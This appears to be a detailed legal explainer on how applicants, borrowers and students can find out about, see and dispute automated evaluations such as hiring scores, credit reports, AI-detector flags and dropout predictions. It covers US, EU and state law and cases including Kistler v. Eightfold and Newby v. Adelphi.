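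In *Zabriskie*, the majority treated the awkwardness of applying these duties to Fannie Mae as a sign that Congress had not meant to cover it. The majority relied on the statute that limits Fannie Mae to dealing with lenders. Eightfold has no such limit, and it already deals with applicants directly. Bhaumik says that to apply for a job at Microsoft, she had to sign in through a website that Eightfold controlled.

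## Finding out that an evaluation exists and seeing it

Erin Kistler could tell that Eightfold was involved in her PayPal applications because its name was in the web address of the form. But according to her complaint, nobody gave her a separate notice that software would evaluate her or showed her the result. What she could have demanded under US law depends largely on whether Eightfold's Match Score is a consumer report. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on that question on 4 August 2026, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). The FCRA already covers background checks, so its rules show what applicants would gain if it covered hiring scores too.

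### Before an employer obtains a report

An employer that wants a consumer report on an applicant must first tell the applicant in writing that it may obtain one, in a document that contains nothing else. The applicant must then authorise the report in writing. Section 1681b of the U.S. Code, *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, sets these rules. According to the complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, Congress added the special rules for employment in 1996, when a Senate committee was worried that errors in reports could harm employees.

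A separate page is harder to miss than a clause in the terms and conditions, but applicants don't learn much from it. The employer only has to disclose that it may obtain a consumer report. This part of the Act doesn't require it to name the agency, describe any software or list the data. Consent is also a weak safeguard, because the section doesn't require an employer to keep considering someone who refuses. Kistler alleges that she could not have opted out of the scoring without making her application less competitive.

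Some applicants get another early notice if their report contains arrests, convictions or other public records that are likely to hurt their chances. Under section 1681k of the U.S. Code, *Public record information for employment purposes*, the agency can tell the applicant that it is reporting these records and to whom. It doesn't have to do this if it keeps strict procedures to make sure the records are complete and up to date. A score calculated from a résumé isn't a public record, so the section would not help an applicant find out about one.

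### Before and after a rejection

An employer that plans to reject an applicant, even partly because of a consumer report, must first give them a copy of the report and a written description of their rights. The applicant can then point out, while the job is still open, that a conviction belongs to someone else. However, section 1681b sets no minimum time between the copy and the rejection. It also gives less protection to truck drivers and others whose working hours the federal transport department can regulate. If they have dealt with the employer only by mail, phone or computer, the employer may reject them first and tell them within three business days.

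This part of the Act has no exception for scores. If Match Score is a consumer report, the copy would have to include whatever Eightfold gave the recruiter, which is the number and the short breakdown.

The duty to provide a copy assumes that somebody decides to reject the applicant. A recruiter who reads the top 30 applications and never opens the rest may not think of this as a decision about the others. The Act's definition of adverse action, which the CFPB quoted in its withdrawn circular, includes any employment decision "that adversely affects any current or prospective employee". Kistler's complaint counts a lower ranking as an adverse action. If that is right, an employer would have to send copies before it used the ranking to choose which applications to read. If only the formal rejection counts, the copy could arrive weeks after the recruiter had filled the interview slots.

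After the rejection, the employer must send a second notice with the agency's name, address and phone number. The notice must explain that the applicant has 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy of the report and can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. It must also say that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. These notice rules do not require the employer to give its reasons either.

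Employers that use a credit score must disclose it, along with its possible range and the main factors that lowered it. This requirement would not cover a hiring score, because the Act defines a credit score as one that lenders use to predict how people will handle credit.

### What the maker's file would show

Applicants who know which consumer reporting agency to ask can also request their file, whether or not anyone has rejected them. Section 1681g of the U.S. Code, *Disclosures to consumers*, requires the agency to disclose all the information in the file at the time of the request. The agency must generally also name its sources and every employer that obtained a report in the past two years.

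But the agency does not have to disclose a person's credit scores or "any other risk scores or predictors" about them. Whether a hiring score is a predictor is open to argument. Match Score fits the ordinary meaning of the word well, and Kistler's complaint cites an Eightfold patent for automatically predicting which candidates are most likely to be hired and successful. But the word comes at the end of a list about credit and risk. Elsewhere in section 1681g, Congress defined a credit score as a lender's tool for predicting credit behaviour, which may also be called a "risk predictor" or "risk score". That definition applies only to the subsection on credit scores, but it suggests that Congress had lending in mind when it used similar words in the exemption.

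The narrow reading would require the maker to disclose a hiring score along with everything else in the file. The broad reading would let the maker withhold the score and perhaps also intermediate results, such as Eightfold's predictions of a candidate's next job title and employer.

Suppose Eightfold's software misread the end of Kistler's last job as 2023 instead of 2025. Even on the broad reading, her file would show the wrong date, its source and the employers that had obtained a report on her in the past two years. It would not show how far the mistake had lowered her score. If instead the model undervalued careers like hers, every fact in the file could be correct and she would find nothing to dispute, as with the borrowers whose scores Equifax miscalculated in 2022. If PayPal had listed a skill that the job didn't need, the mistake would be in the job description, which is not information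 about her.

The exemption is limited to "this paragraph", which covers the contents of the file. The employer's duty to give an applicant a copy before rejecting her is in section 1681b, so the exemption does not apply to it. An applicant could therefore have a right to get her score from PayPal but not from Eightfold, which calculated it. The free copy after a rejection comes from the agency, so the exemption would probably apply to it too. She could collect her scores only from employers that were about to reject her and obeyed the law.

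People who apply for loans have a right to see and understand their credit scores, but Congress has not created an equivalent right for people with a Match Score. An agency that supplies scores for home loans, or develops scores that help lenders predict credit behaviour, must give people their current score on request, though it may charge a reasonable fee. It must also disclose the range of possible scores, the date, who supplied the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. If the number of recent credit enquiries also lowered the score, the agency must add that to the list. Somebody who learns that late payments were the main reason for a low score then knows which entries to check.

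### The European right to an explanation

Under the GDPR, anyone can ask a controller whether it is processing data about them and, if it is, get a copy. This right doesn't depend on being rejected or on what kind of business made the evaluation. A score for a named applicant is information about that person, so the copy should include it. A European student can use the same right if their university has kept a detector's result for an essay, while an American student would have to rely on FERPA.

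A controller that makes solely automated decisions with serious effects must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", both when it obtains the data and when the person asks. The Court of Justice of the EU clarified how much the controller must explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. This information indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not explaining the assessment adequately. The company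 still told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went back to court.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK needed the data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that its answer was true.

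In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision works and of its result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The judges reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. It could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

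An employer following that suggestion might tell an applicant that her score was 2.5, and that it would have been 3.5 if her last job had ended in 2025 instead of 2023. If the job did end in 2025, she has found a factual mistake. She can also challenge a questionable judgement. If she is told that she would have scored 4 by staying in one industry, she can argue that changing industries shouldn't have lowered her score. But an employer can't list every variation when the software uses hundreds of features, and it could leave out the ones that would embarrass it. Rounding scores to the nearest half point would also hide small effects.

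### Trade secrets and proof

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell CK more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business's trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The maker of an evaluation therefore can't refuse access just by calling its method secret, although the authority or court may still keep the formula from the applicant.

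Most applicants could not tell whether the explanation was true. The answer CK received was misleading, and the discrepancy was discovered only because she knew that the operator had refused her. An authority can check this more easily because it can demand all the information it needs from both the controller and any processor working for it.

The process is also slow. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after CK won her case in Austria, and the Vienna court still had to apply it. An employer would have filled almost any vacancy by then.

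Another limitation for job applicants is that the controller has to explain the logic of a decision only if it is solely automated. Since the SCHUFA judgment, a score has counted as such a decision if its user draws strongly on it. If recruiters weigh the score against everything else in the application, the employer would still owe the applicant a copy of her data, but perhaps not an explanation.

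### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Act

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions for making them. It would also let controllers skip the privacy notice in limited situations when they collect data directly from someone. In their opinion on the proposal, the European data protection authorities suggested that people should still be able to ask for that information.

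None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council wants to keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data, which matters to applicants because a narrower definition could reduce what they have a right to see. Until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, the current access rights and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling still apply.

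Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains another right to an explanation. It covers decisions with serious effects that an employer, school or other user bases on the output of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, marks students' work or detects cheating in tests. The user must explain what part the software played in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so Article 86 could help an applicant whose recruiter weighed the software's score against other evidence. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

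Article 86 was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether people can use it yet because the EU has been changing the timetable for high-risk systems. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to set fixed dates for some of the rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. Those rules include Article 26(11), which requires users of a high-risk system to tell people that it is involved in decisions about them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its own date may not have moved. But it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, and if those start later, applicants may be unable to use it until then.

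### California and other states

California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. According to Epstein Becker Green, the rules cover significant decisions such as hiring, firing and pay. A business that replaces human decision-making with software must tell people about it and let them opt out, unless it can document a reason for an exception.

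People can also ask for an explanation afterwards. The business must tell them why it used the software, how the software processed their information to produce an output, and how the business used that output to reach its decision. This is close to what the Court of Justice required, but a Californian business may leave out trade secrets without first showing them to an authority. The rules also don't apply when a person makes the decision and the software only assists, which limits their use in hiring, as it does the GDPR's.

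Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. In May the state proposed that the notice name the product and its developer, but withdrew the proposal in June. Without those names, applicants know that the employer used AI but not which company might hold a file on them.

From October 2027, Connecticut will require a fuller notice that includes the product's trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses and how it assesses them. The requirement applies to technology that interacts directly with applicants or employees, so it may not cover software that ranks applications in the background. Colorado's new law on notices and disclosures takes effect on 1 January 2027.

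The table shows what a rejected applicant could get under the main sets of rules. The FCRA row assumes that a hiring score is a consumer report.

| Rules | Notice | Inputs | Score | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCRA | Separate disclosure before the report, then notices before and after a rejection | Facts in the maker's file, usually with their sources | From the employer before a rejection, but the maker may be able to withhold it | None from the employer or the maker |
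| GDPR | When the controller obtains the data, including notice of solely automated decisions | A copy of the applicant's personal data | Included in the copy | An explanation if the decision is solely automated, with an authority or court weighing trade secrets |
| AI Act, once the relevant articles apply | Under Article 26(11) | No separate right | No separate right | The software's role and the main elements of the decision |
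| California, from January 2027 | Before the business uses the software, if it replaces human decision-making | How the software processed the applicant's information | The outcome, but not necessarily the number | The logic and how the business used the output, without trade secrets |

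## Disputing an entry in a credit or background report

An applicant who finds a mistake in her report can ask the agency to correct it. The FCRA's procedure for this is in section 1681i of the U.S. Code, *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. Suppose a woman applies for a bookkeeping job, and the employer obtains her credit report, which lists an unpaid $1,900 debt that belongs to a stranger with a similar name.

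### From the dispute to the result

The woman tells the agency, free of charge, which entry is wrong and why, and encloses any evidence she has. The agency can drop the dispute if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or that she has given too little information to investigate, but it must tell her so, with its reasons, within five business days of deciding.

Otherwise, the agency has five business days to notify the furnisher, in this case a debt collector, and pass on all the relevant information she sent. It must also consider that information itself. It has 30 days to finish, a limit Congress set in 1996 to replace "a reasonable period of time". If she sends more relevant evidence during the 30 days, the agency can take up to 15 more days, unless it has already found that the entry is wrong or can't be verified.

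The agency must correct or delete an entry that is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. The last of these helps her most, because she doesn't have to prove that the debt is someone else's. If the collector has lost its paperwork, the agency should delete the entry.

The agency must send her the result and a revised report within five business days of finishing its investigation. She can then ask how the agency checked the entry and ask it to notify employers that received the old version. If the entry stays, she can add a statement, which the agency can limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports that contain the debt must note that she disputes it and include her statement or a summary of it.

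A reporting agency can restore a deleted debt to a report only if the furnisher certifies that the entry is complete and accurate. The agency must tell the person within five business days of restoring it.

If an agency deletes the entry within three business days of receiving the dispute, it doesn't have to contact the furnisher. It only has to phone the person who filed the dispute promptly and confirm the deletion in writing with a new report.

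### Two digits in reply

Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), which the company accepted without admitting or denying the findings. It sends most debt disputes to furnishers through e-OSCAR, an online system it owns jointly with three other agencies.

If the woman writes a two-page letter, an Equifax employee reduces it to one or two numeric codes for the type of dispute. The employee may add a short description and should attach her documents. The collector replies with a two-digit code indicating whether the entry is accurate or should be changed or deleted. Equifax then updates the file or leaves it unchanged, almost entirely automatically. The form gives the collector no way to explain what it checked.

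A furnisher has its own duty under the Act to investigate and report back, but it might only compare the entry with the records that produced the mistake. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) describes a CFPB case against American Honda Finance. The lender let customers defer car payments during the pandemic and promised to report their accounts as current, but then reported the deferred accounts as delinquent. Checking only whether the payments had arrived would have upheld the error, as it would have for the borrower in Senator Proxmire's 1969 speech.

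The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) compares the credit bureaus to "a judge who always rules for the defendant" because they accept whatever the furnisher replies. The organisation made much the same complaint about dispute codes in *Automated Injustice* (2009).

The CFPB's findings about Equifax largely support this criticism. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without review, even when the consumer's documents contradicted it. It rejected otherwise reliable documents because they showed only part of an account number, and its staff didn't look at most documents submitted online. Some result letters told people that Equifax had both verified and deleted the same item. The CFPB has also sued Experian over its handling of disputes. According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*,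 a judge refused to dismiss the case in October 2025, and the parties were still gathering evidence in 2026.

But most people who complained in the FTC's study got at least one entry changed, though trained associates had drafted their letters, which may have helped. Some of the changes may have been made without any checking. In December 2023, e-OSCAR added a reply code for information that was accurate when the furnisher last submitted it but that the furnisher had deleted under its own policy. A furnisher can use that code when deleting a debt is cheaper than investigating it.

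More careful checking would be expensive. If Equifax employees spent 15 minutes on each of 765,000 disputes a month, the work would take about 191,000 hours, or roughly 1,200 full-time staff.

Equifax handled bankruptcy disputes differently, but no better. It sent them to a company that searched public records automatically, and before February 2023 it generally didn't forward the consumer's documents. Its policies did not include checking the federal courts' cheap online database, even when the documents contradicted the search results. An agency can check a disputed conviction in a background report against the court's file. That would resolve most cases of mistaken identity, but not the case of the New Jersey man whose 1981 burglary arrest was still listed as pending in the state's own records.

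Deleted debts can also reappear on a report. Equifax's system generally blocked an entry only if it matched the deleted one almost exactly, so a debt could reappear when one collector sold it to another. The FTC's study found very few such cases, but the researchers checked only once.

### The industry's reply

The Consumer Data Industry Association (2026), which represents credit bureaus and background check companies, blames much of the trouble on credit-repair firms. These firms often promise to remove negative entries, including accurate ones. The association says they use AI to send so many disputes that agencies and furnishers can't finish investigating in time, and accurate entries are removed by default.

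The CFPB's order found that Equifax had missed deadlines in numerous instances and had sometimes deleted entries whether or not the furnisher said they were correct, which gives some support to the idea that overdue disputes can lead to deletions. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the CFPB has also said that people use AI agents to flood its own complaint system with "duplicative and spurious" submissions. But a complaint to the CFPB is different from a dispute with a credit bureau, and neither source shows what share of disputes is bogus.

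The association made its argument in a letter to California's financial regulator, which was considering whether to make agencies register and report data. It opposed reporting on disputes, saying that bogus ones would swamp the figures. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) asked the same regulator to require annual figures on disputes and their outcomes. Such figures would help show who is right, although an agency can't count bogus disputes without investigating enough disputes to identify them.

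Both sides could be right. Large numbers of bogus disputes give agencies a reason to process disputes by code, and coded checks are bad at telling the woman's letter from a form letter. Equifax also presumed that a dispute was frivolous if the person had already disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days and offered nothing new. That rule would stop some credit-repair firms, but also people whose first disputes Equifax had handled badly.

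### What counts as inaccurate

The Act requires agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so an agency can report something false without breaking the rule if its procedures were reasonable. Courts generally treat information as inaccurate if it is literally true but seriously misleading, which could include listing one conviction three times.

Courts usually expect someone who sues over a failed reinvestigation to show that the entry was wrong. They have disagreed about what to do when whether it was wrong depends on a legal question. In *Carvalho v. Equifax* (2010), a patient argued that she owed nothing on a medical bill until the provider had billed her insurer properly. The Ninth Circuit ruled against her, reasoning that credit bureaus are not courts. That makes sense for her case, because a clerk reviewing a file within 30 days is badly placed to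 decide who owes what under an insurance contract.

Credit bureaus and furnishers have since used the same argument in cases of identity theft, according to the National Consumer Law Center. In *Milgram v. Chase Bank* (2023), the thief had pleaded guilty, but the Eleventh Circuit still found it legally unresolved whether the victim was liable, because the thief might have appeared to have authority to act for her. In *Reyes v. Equifax* (2025), the Fifth Circuit ruled against a man who said a credit card debt came from identity theft, because no court had yet decided that the debt was invalid.

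The National Consumer Law Center argues that these rulings put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since the Act requires agencies to delete what they can't verify. Under President Biden, the CFPB and the FTC told several courts that disputes over legal questions were covered too. In one of those cases, *Sessa v. TransUnion* (2023), TransUnion had listed a large final payment on a car lease that the customer would owe only if she bought the car. The Second Circuit declined to exclude all legal questions and asked whether the error was "objectively and readily verifiable". Somebody could check this entry by reading the lease. The Fourth Circuit took a similar approach in 2025.

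Victims can still lose under the newer test. In *Suluki v. Credit One Bank* (2025), the Second Circuit ruled for the furnisher in a case of alleged identity theft within a family. Claims are strongest when the furnisher's own records contradict the report. In January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let a woman's lawsuit proceed against three agencies that had reported a growing balance after her card issuer credited the fees and interest back to her, according to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026).

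The bookkeeper's dispute is mostly factual, because the collector can compare her address and Social Security number with the debtor's. It would become partly legal if the collector replied that she had guaranteed the debtor's loan.

### The vacancy

A dispute may correct the report too late for the applicant to get the job. Employers choose how long to wait between sending the report and rejecting the applicant. They commonly allow about five business days, which FTC staff called reasonable in a 1997 letter. If the bookkeeper receives her report on a Monday and disputes the debt two days later, an employer that waits five business days could reject her the following Monday, even if the dispute is still open.

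| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The employer sends her a copy of the report |
| Wednesday 3 March | The agency receives her dispute |
| Monday 8 March | The employer's wait ends. This is also the last day for the agency to use the three-day shortcut |
| Tuesday 9 March | The employer rejects her and offers the job to someone else. The agency must notify the collector by the end of the day |
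| Thursday 1 April | The agency must finish its reinvestigation |
| Thursday 8 April | The agency must have sent her the result |

The agency could wait until the day she lost the job to contact the collector and still meet every deadline. Even if she had disputed the entry on 1 March, the agency could have taken until 30 March, three weeks after the rejection. If she sent more evidence in late March, the 1 April deadline could move to 16 April.

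A dispute can take longer if the employer bought the report from a reseller, a company that combines other agencies' data. A reseller has five business days to work out whether it caused the mistake. If it didn't, it passes the dispute to the agency that supplied the data, and that agency's 30 days start only then. For the bookkeeper, that could move the deadline to 8 April.

She can send her evidence to the employer and ask it to wait, but the Act doesn't require it to keep the job open. The correction would mainly help with her next application.

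### Disputing a hiring score

If a court decided that Eightfold's Match Score is a consumer report, and PayPal sent Erin Kistler a copy showing a score of 2.5, she could dispute any "item of information contained in a consumer's file". That would include her job dates and perhaps the score itself, but not the model's weights, because they aren't information about her.

Eightfold calculated the 2.5 score itself, so it would have no furnisher to ask about it. Most of the facts behind the score came from Kistler's résumé, so asking the source would mean asking her. She could correct a misread date. But if she accepts every fact and objects only to the score, no one outside Eightfold can confirm or deny it.

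A score also can't be checked against an outside record. A debt collector has account records and a court has case files, but Eightfold would have only its own model. Rerunning the model would reveal a malfunction, but not whether the prediction was accurate.

Because there is no outside record to check a score against, the requirement to delete what the agency can't verify would, read literally, oblige Eightfold to delete any score that an applicant disputed. Eightfold could answer that Congress was thinking of facts. If Kistler sued, she would probably lose, because the judge would probably ask her to show an error that somebody could objectively verify, and without an outside record she couldn't show one in a forecast.

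Deleting the score might not help Kistler anyway, because she would then have no score at all, whereas the bookkeeper's report improves once a false debt is removed. A recruiter who opens only the top-ranked applications might never open hers, and so would not see a 100-word statement attached to it.

If she then applied to Microsoft, Eightfold would calculate a new score for a different job. The company could argue that this score was new information, not a deleted entry being restored, so nobody would have to certify it or tell her about it, even if it rested on the same misjudgement.

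## Inspecting and amending a student record

FERPA covers any school that receives money from the US Department of Education, whoever made the evaluation. This gives students an advantage over Erin Kistler, who has to persuade a court that the maker of her score is a consumer reporting agency. But FERPA lets students see much more than it lets them change, because the department treats it as a law about accurate record-keeping.

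### From the request to the statement

Suppose the community college student whose essay a detector flagged wants to remove the finding of dishonesty before applying to a university. The US Department of Education's *FERPA* regulations set out the procedure. The college must let the student inspect the file within a reasonable time, and no more than 45 days after the request. It must respond to reasonable requests to explain what is in the file. It can't charge for finding the records, but it may charge for copies unless the fee would effectively keep the student from seeing the records. It can't destroy the records while the request is open, which could preserve a detector report that the software would otherwise delete.

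FERPA has no exemption like the FCRA's for risk scores and predictors, so the student can see the detector's score if the college has kept it. It is less clear how much explanation the student could demand. The college can explain what a score of 84% means, but it probably doesn't know how the software arrived at that number, and no rule expressly requires it to find out.

The student can then ask the college to amend anything that is inaccurate, misleading or an invasion of privacy. A college that refuses must tell the student about the right to a hearing. Anyone without a direct interest in the outcome, including a college official, can conduct the hearing. In a letter to a parent, the US Department of Education (2004) advised that a school would not ordinarily choose the person who had refused the request or one of their close colleagues. The student can present evidence and, at their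 own expense, bring a lawyer. The college must base its decision only on the evidence from the hearing and give the decision and reasons in writing.

A student who loses can add a statement to the record. The college must keep it with the contested entry and include it whenever it discloses that entry. In the same letter, the department told the parent that a school can't gather a family's statements in one place, because somebody could then read an entry without seeing the objection to it. The regulations contain no word limit like the one the FCRA allows.

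The 45 days for inspection is the only fixed deadline. The college has "a reasonable time" for each of the later steps, which are answering the request for an amendment, holding the hearing and deciding. If the student asked to see the file on 1 March, the college could wait until 15 April, and a university that chose its transfer students on 1 April would have read the unamended finding. FERPA also doesn't require a school to delete what it can't verify, and in that respect the student is worse off than somebody disputing a debt.

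### Which machine evaluations are education records

An education record can be in any medium, and a company acting for the school can hold it, so an essay score counts whether it is in the school's gradebook or held for the school by a testing contractor. Parents can also inspect records held by a state education department. The right to an amendment seems to apply only to schools and districts, because the regulations treat state departments as educational agencies only in the part on inspection.

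A cheating flag in the school's account with a detection company should also be an education record. Schools can share students' work with a contractor without consent if the contractor does a job that employees would otherwise do and the school directly controls how the contractor uses and keeps the records. A school that relies on this rule to send essays to a detection company would struggle to argue that the company isn't acting for it. If an instructor pastes an essay into a free detector from a private account, the company has no relationship with the school, and the student probably can't inspect or amend the company's copy.

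The regulations exclude notes that stay in the sole possession of the person who wrote them, serve only as a memory aid, and are open to nobody else except a temporary substitute. An instructor who writes a detector's score of 84% in a notebook doesn't have to show it to the student. The exclusion ends when the instructor passes the score to the college's academic integrity office. The exclusion rarely matters in a formal case, because someone has to share the evidence. But if the instructor lowers the grade because of the score and tells nobody, the student can inspect the grade but not the reason for it.

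FERPA also gives no rights to people who never attended the school. GPTZero or Pangram flagged the admissions essays of some honest applicants to the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied. Those applicants could use FERPA to see such a flag only if they later enrolled.

### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which predicted whether pupils would finish high school on time. The department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that pupils in grades 6 to 9 received scores from 0 to 100. A score of 60 meant that 60% of similar earlier pupils had graduated on time. The department calculated the score from the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, along with the pupil's school and demographic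 details.

The software then compared the score with a threshold of 78.5, allowing for a margin of error. A pupil with a score of 74 and a margin of 3 was labelled high risk, because even 77 is below the threshold. With a margin of 6, the same score was labelled moderate risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that high school counsellors were the main users and sorted incoming ninth-graders by these labels. A prediction made in middle school could therefore reach the high school before the pupil did.

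Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, learned about DEWS only when a reporter contacted them in their third year. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), they say they were shocked that the state used race to predict who would graduate. Townsend also recalls a counsellor who would not recommend her for advanced classes because of her earlier grades. She doesn't blame DEWS, but she didn't know about the score, so she could not have asked whether it played a part.

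Parents had a right to the scores. In its guidebook *Student Data Access* (2016), the department defined an education record as any personally identifiable data about a student that it received or maintained, which would include a DEWS score. Parents could not log in to the department's secure tools, but they could ask for their child's records. But they might not know that a score existed. FERPA requires schools to notify families of their rights every year, but the notice doesn't have to list the records the school keeps.

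A parent who obtained a score could have asked the district to correct a wrong number of absences or suspensions. Challenging the label would have been harder, because the school could defend it with the same figures a parent could use to call it misleading. Townsend and Newton write that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Perdomo and colleagues found that 70% of pupils labeled high-risk graduated on time, compared with nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk and about 90% of all pupils. The high-risk label was wrong for most of the pupils who had it if it meant that they would not graduate on time, but right if it meant that they were about three times as likely as average not to.

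The two sources also disagree about how accurate DEWS is for students of different races. Townsend and Newton write that it was wrong more often for Black and Hispanic students, while Perdomo and colleagues found its predictions more accurate for non-White students. The sources may be measuring different things, since a system can rank the students in a group well and still raise more false alarms about them than about other students.

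The state recommended that schools help high-risk pupils first. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that the high-risk label raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by about 5%, but the plausible range ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. They also calculated that the state could have directed help just as well by looking only at schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded how schools responded to the scores, so a family could rarely have found out what the label had led to.

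The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed the scores from its dashboard on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the department called this a pause while it explored tools that better met schools' needs, and did not mention telling the families of pupils it had already scored.

### When the record moves

A school may send a student's records to a new school without consent, even after the student has enrolled there, as long as the purpose relates to enrolment or transfer. The old school must make a reasonable attempt to tell the family, unless the family started the transfer or the school's annual notice mentions that it forwards records. Since 2001, federal law has also required every state to have a procedure for sending records of a pupil's suspensions and expulsions to the next primary or secondary school.

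Under US Department of Education regulations, families can also ask the old school for a copy of what it sent and for a hearing on the contents. The community college student could therefore find out whether the university received the detector's report or only the finding of dishonesty. If it received only the finding, the student has to go back to the college for the evidence behind it.

The student has FERPA rights over the university's copy only after starting to attend. If the university rejects the application because of the finding, FERPA gives the student no right to inspect or correct that copy.

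### Grades that no teacher gave

The regulations allow a challenge to anything "inaccurate" or "misleading", but the US Department of Education doesn't read this to cover unfair grades. In its 2004 letter, the department wrote that a family can't challenge a grade or evaluation "unless it has been inaccurately recorded". LawHelpMN's *Education Records and FERPA*, a legal guide for people in Minnesota, gives the example of an A on a test that somebody entered in the gradebook as a D. Sacaton Schools, an Arizona district, also excludes opinions, disciplinary rulings and placement decisions in its official guidance to families. A form reply that the department has used for complaints includes a standard line to the same effect, so many families have probably tried to bring such challenges.

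The department's main source is a statement that Senators James Buckley and Claiborne Pell put in the Congressional Record in December 1974 to explain their amendments to the new law. They wrote that the right was "not intended to overturn established standards and procedures" for challenging a school's substantive decisions. This limit makes sense because a hearing officer who didn't teach the course is badly placed to regrade an essay, and schools usually have their own appeals process.

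That reason is weaker when no teacher has read the essay, as with most essays in grades 3 to 8 in the Massachusetts state tests. The department's letter refers to decisions by "school officials", and a parent could argue that a scoring program isn't one. But the senators referred to decisions "made by an educational institution", and a program's marks arguably become the school's decisions when the school adopts them. The senators' wording favours the school, and their statement carries more weight because the letter relies on it.

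The table applies the department's reading to some mistakes that could involve software. Only the first outcome is certain.

| What the record contains | What went wrong | Can FERPA's procedure change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 78, when the teacher gave 88 | Somebody mistyped the mark | Yes |
| 0 out of 7, when the essay deserved 6 | The scoring software malfunctioned | Probably, since nobody decided to give a 0 |
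| 62, when a lecturer would have given 74 | The software worked normally and undervalued the essay | Probably not, if the school adopted the mark |
| A note that the student admitted using AI | The student made no such admission | Probably |
| A finding of dishonesty | The panel believed a false flag | Probably not, since it is a disciplinary ruling |

The student could still argue that the record of the 62 is misleading if it presents a machine's mark as a lecturer's assessment. If the student won, the record might gain a note that software marked the essay, but the mark would not go up.

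If Turnitin's AI detector gave an essay a score of 84% and the student's file records that score, the entry is accurate even if the student wrote every word. FERPA's hearing is therefore of little use to most students whose work a detector has wrongly flagged, and they have to rely on the school's own appeals and then on a court or an ombudsman.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

In January 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of Orion Newby, whose professor had relied on an AI detector. The ruling, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), comes from the Supreme Court in Nassau County, which is a trial court despite its name.

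Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi in 2024 in a support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. That November he submitted a history essay he had written with help from one of the programme's tutors. Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%, and the professor gave it a zero. According to Newby, the professor also thought the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student (Plagiarism Today, *Adelphi University Sued Over AI Allegation*, 2025). The professor reported that Newby denied using AI but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

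Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and told him to attend a plagiarism workshop or be barred from registering for classes. The next day the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the office to make its own decision, but its system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed, and the same officer denied the appeal two days later.

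Courts in New York give private universities wide discretion over discipline, so Judge Randy Sue Marber could consider only whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. She found that it had done both. The professor's email undermined the accusation on which everything else depended. Adelphi had also ignored the results from the other two detectors, denied Newby an adviser in violation of its code of conduct, and let one person decide both the case and the appeal.

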